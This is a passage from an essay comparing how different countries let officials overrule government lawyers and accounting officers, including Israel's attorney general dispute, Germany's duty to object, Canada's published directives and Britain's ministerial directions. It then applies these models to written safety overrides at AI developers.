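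England's hold would be the easiest part to adopt. A developer could let its safety officer delay a release, for up to perhaps 21 days, until the directors had met and replied in writing. It could also require a vote of the full board, after independent advice, before anyone dismissed the officer. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer neither this power nor this protection.

The thresholds for reporting are much harder to transfer to safety officers. A legal officer asks whether a bill or decision breaks a rule, and it makes sense to report when it probably does. A safety officer who thinks a model has a 3% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people should object, even though she expects the release to go well. A duty to report only when a disaster was more likely than not would be nearly useless. A "credible argument" test would be worse, because a developer can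 nearly always find a credible argument that its model is safe. The safety officer's threshold has to be a level of risk, such as a 1% chance of a defined catastrophe.

Even with a number like that, two competent people could estimate 0.1% and 3% from the same tests. Lawyers disagree too, but they can argue from statutes and earlier judgments, and a court may eventually rule on who was right, which a safety officer can rarely expect. For example, the High Court's endorsement of the 2010 report on prisoner voting made Collins's objection in 2025 much harder to dismiss.

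There is also less reason to let a chief executive overrule her than to let Parliament overrule an Attorney-General. New Zealand's MPs answer to voters, and they could repeal the ban on prisoners voting when they changed their minds. A chief executive doesn't answer to the people a model might harm, and the company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

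## Government lawyers whose objection binds or must be overruled in writing

New Zealand's ministers can proceed with a bill after their Attorney-General has reported against it, and English councillors can go ahead with a proposal once a monitoring officer's hold on it expires. Israel's cabinet must drop a plan that its attorney general says is illegal, unless a court disagrees with her. In Germany, Canada and Britain, superiors can overrule certain officials, not all of them lawyers, but may have to do so in writing. British ministers can also reject their lawyers' advice without anyone outside government finding out.

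### Where Israel's rule comes from

In Israel, judges made the attorney general's legal opinions binding on the government. In 1962 a committee of jurists had advised that the cabinet should normally follow the attorney general's view of the law but could decide for itself in a particular case. The Supreme Court went further in 1993, when it ordered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to dismiss a minister, Aryeh Deri, and a deputy minister, Raphael Pinhasi. Both faced criminal charges, but Rabin wanted to keep them. In Pinhasi's case, Justice Aharon Barak wrote that the attorney general's opinion binds the government until a court rules otherwise, and that the attorney general speaks for the government in court.

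The second part of that ruling makes the first much stronger. A minister who rejects the advice will probably face a lawsuit, and the state's lawyer may refuse to defend him or even side with the people suing. Attorneys general have sometimes let a minister hire a private lawyer, but the minister needed their permission.

Critics say that making the attorney general's advice binding gives an unelected official a veto over elected ones. According to JNS's *Bill to split attorney general role clears key Knesset committee hurdle*, the attorney general was for decades a legal adviser who shared the government's politics, and the office became more independent under Meir Shamgar and then Barak, who both later became judges. One of them wrote the judgment that made the office's advice binding. The attorney general also heads the criminal prosecution service. Supporters of splitting the role call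 this a conflict of interest, according to Ynetnews' *Knesset backs first reading of controversial attorney general bill*, because an adviser needs ministers' trust and a prosecutor may have to indict them.

Defenders reply that someone has to say what the law is before a court does, and that ministers shouldn't do it for themselves. Gil Limon, a deputy attorney general, warned that a government free to ignore the advice would decide what the law was, and so would not be subject to the rule of law (צימוקי (2026), in *המתקפה החריפה של המשנה ליועמ"שית*). The attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, has cited the Bar-On Hebron affair, according to Israel National News' *Bill to split role of Attorney General passes first reading*. In 1997, police in that affair investigated whether Benjamin Netanyahu's government had chosen an attorney general who would be lenient with Deri. A commission led by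 Shamgar then recommended that a professional committee screen candidates for the post, and rejected splitting the office.

"Veto" is also too strong, because ministers can take the attorney general to court and win. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Netanyahu's choice of Roman Gofman to run the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, although Baharav-Miara had asked the judges to reject him, according to JNS's *Knesset passes in first reading bill to split AG role*. Ynetnews' *High Court halts Smotrich's E1 housing plans* reports a case she won in October. She had ordered that tenders for more than 1,000 homes in E1, a politically sensitive area near Ma'ale Adumim, be delayed until after the election, and three judges rejected a petition against the order by the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich.

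But the critics are right that the burden falls on the government. It has to wait for a court, and the delay alone can decide the matter, as it did for anyone who wanted those tenders opened before the vote.

### The attempts to remove Baharav-Miara and weaken her office

Netanyahu's cabinet voted unanimously to dismiss Baharav-Miara in August 2025, bypassing the professional committee headed by a retired Supreme Court judge. The Supreme Court struck down the dismissal. She stayed in her post, and the coalition began trying to change the position itself.

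On 15 July 2026 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted 65 to 51 to limit the attorney general's powers, according to *Law limiting the Attorney General's powers approved* (Baruch, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will let the government reject the attorney general's opinions except on criminal matters, and decide what the state argues in court. If she won't argue the government's position, it can hire another lawyer, and she then can't appear in the case without the government's permission. The original bill would also have split her office in two, but the coalition dropped that part.

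To override a written opinion, the government must declare that the opinion does not reflect the law and report this to a Knesset committee, according to Ynetnews' *Knesset passes sweeping law allowing government to override attorney general*. On paper, Israel would join the countries where a lawyer's objection can be overruled only on the record. However, a governing coalition usually has a majority on such committees, so the report might go mainly to the ministers' allies.

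Ynetnews also describes a worry about criminal cases. Suppose the attorney general advises that a payment to a minister's donor is illegal, and the cabinet declares it legal. If she later prosecutes the minister, his lawyers can cite the declaration in his defence. The override would then protect the politicians who made it, even though requiring a signature is meant to hold the signer responsible.

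The government must also decide within 30 days of the law taking effect how to appoint future attorneys general. Critics fear it could use this decision to remove Baharav-Miara without going through the professional committee. Opponents filed at least four petitions against the law in the Supreme Court, according to JNS's *Knesset approves law reducing authority of Israeli attorney general*.

Netanyahu's coalition then lost its majority in the October election, and a bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, introduced a bill to repeal the law. A special Knesset committee approved the bill eight to none on 30 November while the outgoing coalition stayed away (Levaton, *Knesset panel advances repeal of law curbing attorney general’s powers*). Simcha Rothman, who had steered the law through parliament, called the process a farce because his law had gone through more than 60 committee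 sessions. The committee's legal adviser, Gur Bligh, told members that repeal would keep the present position, in which an opinion binds until a court rules otherwise (Ynet, *גוש איזנקוט מתקדם בביטול מהפכת לוין*).

That night the Knesset passed the repeal on its first reading by 53 votes to 35 (The Times of Israel, *Knesset advances bill repealing legislation that weakens the attorney general*). The bill still needed two more readings. Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government, with a possible 14-day extension, and if he failed, the president could turn to someone else, including Netanyahu (Fakti.bg, *The Knesset Takes a Step Toward Repealing Netanyahu’s Reform*). In early December 2026, the attorney general's advice was therefore still binding, but it might not be in January.

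### The German duty to object

German law gives an ordinary civil servant much less power than Israel's attorney general has, but it specifies exactly what she must do if she doubts that an order is lawful. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act applies to federal civil servants generally, whether or not they are lawyers. It makes each official fully and personally responsible for the legality of what she does at work, so a superior's order is not by itself an excuse.

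Suppose an official in a licensing agency receives an instruction to issue a permit that she thinks is illegal.

1. She must tell her immediate superior without delay. She has no choice about this, and the agency could discipline her for keeping quiet.
2. If the superior maintains the instruction and she still has doubts, she must go to the next superior up.
3. If that person confirms the instruction, she must carry it out. She is now free of her own responsibility for its legality.
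4. She can demand the confirmation in writing.

Even with signed confirmation, she must refuse to do anything that violates human dignity, or that is a crime or regulatory offence she could recognise as one. So she may have to issue a permit that she believes is based on a misreading of the planning rules, but she must refuse to issue one that she can see is part of a bribe.

If an urgent matter can't wait for the higher superior, the immediate superior's order can have the same effect, and the official can ask for written confirmation straight afterwards.

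The procedure makes objecting a normal part of the job and gives the higher superior a reason to think before confirming. It's also quick, since nobody has to convene a panel. But the written confirmation goes to the official, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to parliament. Two superiors who both want the permit issued can therefore settle the matter in an afternoon without the public finding out.

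The confirmation also shifts less liability than it seems to. Under Germany's constitution, the state normally pays when an official's breach of duty injures someone, and it can recover the money from the official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The confirmation mostly protects her against that claim and against discipline, which is still useful to an official worried about her pension.

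### Canada's published directives to prosecutors

Canada's Director of Public Prosecutions runs federal prosecutions on behalf of the Attorney General, a cabinet minister who is also the Minister of Justice. Under section 10 of the Director of Public Prosecutions Act, the minister can override the director by directing how a particular case is handled, but must put the directive in writing and publish it in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal. Either of them can delay publication in the interests of justice, but not beyond the end of the case. The minister can also take over a prosecution after publishing a notice.

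The director has better job security than most of the officials in this comparison. She serves a seven-year term, and the government can remove her only for cause and with the support of a House of Commons resolution.

The SNC-Lavalin affair tested these rules. In September 2018 the director, Kathleen Roussel, decided not to negotiate a settlement with the engineering company SNC-Lavalin, which faced bribery and fraud charges and wanted to avoid a conviction. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and his staff repeatedly pressed the Attorney General, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to reconsider. She could have ordered Roussel to negotiate, which would apparently have been the first published directive on a particular case, but she refused. In January 2019 Trudeau moved her to another ministry, and she resigned from the cabinet the next month. Canada's ethics commissioner later found that Trudeau had improperly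 tried to influence her. A division of the company pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2019.

The publication rule seems to have helped. Nobody could quietly order Roussel to change her decision, so the pressure fell on Wilson-Raybould, who would have had to sign the order. But the rule covers only the directive, not the meetings and phone calls in which other people urge the minister to sign one. The public learned about those from the press and from Wilson-Raybould's testimony. She also had no protection comparable to Roussel's, and Trudeau could move her whenever he liked.

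### Britain's ministerial directions

The closest model for a safety objection comes from the accounting officer in a British government department, who usually isn't giving legal advice. The accounting officer is the department's most senior civil servant and answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. Under Treasury rules, spending must be within the department's legal powers, meet the standards expected of public bodies, offer value for money, and be feasible.

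If a minister wants to spend money on something that fails a test, the accounting officer must write to the minister, explain the objection and ask for a formal direction. The minister can change the plan, abandon it or sign the direction. Once the minister has signed, the officer carries out the plan and no longer has to answer for that decision. Copies go to the Treasury and to the head of the National Audit Office, who passes the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The government normally publishes the exchange, but it can wait if publication would harm the public interest.

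In April 2022 the Home Office's accounting officer, Matthew Rycroft, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he couldn't show her plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was good value. He accepted that it might be, but said it would pay for itself only if it deterred people from crossing the Channel in small boats, and that the evidence for this was too uncertain. Patel replied that it would be wrong to let a lack of modelling delay the policy, and directed him to proceed. The public could read both letters within days. The next government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. By then four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily. Court rulings had stopped the forced removals that were supposed to deter people, so the outcome doesn't prove Rycroft right about deterrence.

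Ministers usually sign fewer than ten directions a year. In 2020 they signed well over a dozen, because they wanted pandemic support schemes running before anyone could do the normal calculations. Sometimes the minister and the official agree that a plan should go ahead, and the official only wants a record that the plan failed a test, so a direction doesn't always mean the minister has been foolish.

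A direction can also help outsiders challenge a decision. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for overseas aid, objected to paying about £234 million towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he thought a bad use of aid money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, overruled him in writing. Auditors and a parliamentary committee made the disagreement public, a campaign group sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the payments unlawful. Lankester's objection became evidence in the case, although he had objected on economic rather than legal grounds.

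### Legal advice that British ministers can reject in private

The British government is much more secretive about its legal advice. The Attorney General and the other law officers, who are politicians, advise it on its most difficult legal questions. By convention, nobody may reveal outside government what they advised, or even whether they advised, without their consent. The usual defence is that lawyers will be franker, and ministers more willing to ask them, if neither expects the advice to become public.

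Parliament can occasionally force the government to publish its lawyers' advice. In December 2018 the House of Commons found the government in contempt for withholding the Attorney General's full advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the government published it the next day. Usually, though, outsiders learn that a government lawyer objected only if the lawyer resigns.

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, because she believed that invading without another United Nations resolution would be illegal. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had told Parliament in a short answer that the war was lawful, leaving out the doubts he had expressed in longer private advice ten days earlier. When the government released Wilmshurst's resignation letter two years later, it removed a passage in which she wrote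 that Goldsmith had changed his mind. Channel 4 News obtained the missing passage.

Her superior, Michael Wood, agreed with her about the law but stayed. In January 2003 he had warned the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, in writing, and Straw had written back that he noted the advice but didn't accept it, which was in effect a written override. But no rule required Straw to send a copy to anyone outside government, and the public first saw the exchange when the Iraq Inquiry released it in 2010. If Wilmshurst had stayed too, the public might have gone years without a clear sign that the Foreign Office's lawyers thought the war illegal.

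Jonathan Jones, head of the government's legal department, resigned in September 2020 over a bill that would have let ministers override parts of the Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland. His short letter gave no reasons, so journalists had to get them from other people. That day, a minister told the Commons that the bill would break international law in a "specific and limited way". Lord Keen, the law officer for Scotland, resigned the following week. The government withdrew the disputed clauses in December after reaching a deal with the EU.

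Resigning is a poor way to record an objection. The objector gives up her job and may still be unable to explain her reasons without breaking confidentiality. Her employer also loses the person best placed to object next time. OpenAI likewise lost the person who oversaw its safety reports when David Robinson left.

### Legal advisers in the armed forces

Military commanders can also ignore their lawyers' advice. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders at the appropriate level. An adviser might warn that a planned air strike would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it offers. The article doesn't require the commander to follow the advice, reply to it or keep a record. But he can be prosecuted for a war crime if he orders an illegal attack, and a record of the warning would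 make it hard for him to claim ignorance. The article doesn't protect the adviser's job either. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its forces use legal advisers in much the same way. In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to replace the most senior military lawyers and said he didn't want them to be "roadblocks".

### What a written override would need at an AI developer

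The accounting officer is a better example for an AI developer than any of the lawyers, because most safety objections are about evidence rather than illegality. Rycroft said that nobody had shown the Rwanda plan would work, not that it would fail. A head of biology testing might say the same about a model's safeguards. The spending also had to wait for Patel's signature. A developer could likewise require a signed override before a model goes into training, internal use or release over a safety officer's written objection.

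The person who makes the decision should sign the override, which at OpenAI and Anthropic usually means the chief executive. OpenAI lets its chief executive designate someone else to accept the remaining risk, but this should not apply to overrides. Otherwise a product manager could sign for a risk that the chief executive wanted to take. The document should contain the objection in the objector's own words, the signer's reply, and the level of risk the signer accepts. It should also have an expiry date, because an override for a two-week trial shouldn't cover a worldwide launch six months later.

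An override procedure would strengthen some safety roles and weaken others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so it would have more influence if the chief executive had to answer each of its objections in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may already have a veto, if decisions require approval from both the officer and the chief executive. Letting the chief executive override the officer in writing would then weaken the role, roughly as the Knesset did in July when it turned binding advice into advice that the government could reject and report.

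The objector should get a copy of the written override immediately, as a German official can. Before the model is released, at least one copy should also go to somebody the signer doesn't control. At OpenAI that could be the Safety and Security Committee, which can still halt the launch, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body is fully independent of management, so somebody outside the company should get a copy too. California's attorney general already has a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff and could ask for every override since the previous meeting. An embedded evaluator could receive copies of overrides concerning the models it is studying.

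The company could announce at launch that an override exists and publish its text later, as with entries in an objection register. Canada's rule on directives suggests adding a final deadline for publication, which the company shouldn't be able to extend alone.

A written override would shift less liability from an engineer at a US AI developer than from a German civil servant. If a model she tested helped someone commit a crime, the injured people would sue the company, so she is unlikely to have to pay damages. Her main risk is losing her job and her unvested shares, so a contract that protects her from dismissal would help her more than any transfer of liability. The override should still state that she has done her duty.

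Signing a written override could increase a chief executive's personal legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts can hold directors personally liable if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. If the warning were attached to the override, the chief executive would find it very hard to deny having known about it. But shareholders usually bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people a model has hurt. Courts are also lenient with executives who make honest mistakes. California's SB 53 imposes its penalties on the developer, and a private document can't shift them to the chief executive.

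A company could add its own penalty. For example, the signer's contract could cancel part of a bonus, or some unvested shares, if the harm described in the objection happened within three years. The signer would then lose something even if nobody sued. A chief executive worth billions might not care much about the bonus, but would probably care about the document becoming public.

Some orders should not bind an employee even when a superior confirms them in writing, as is the case in Germany. If the chief executive tells the head of biology testing to certify that a test took place when it didn't, a written override shouldn't oblige her to do so, because she would be signing a false statement. She could also refuse to take part in a release that she can see breaks the law. For dangers that aren't illegal, the company would have to set the limit in advance, perhaps as a level of estimated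 risk above which only the full board could approve the model.
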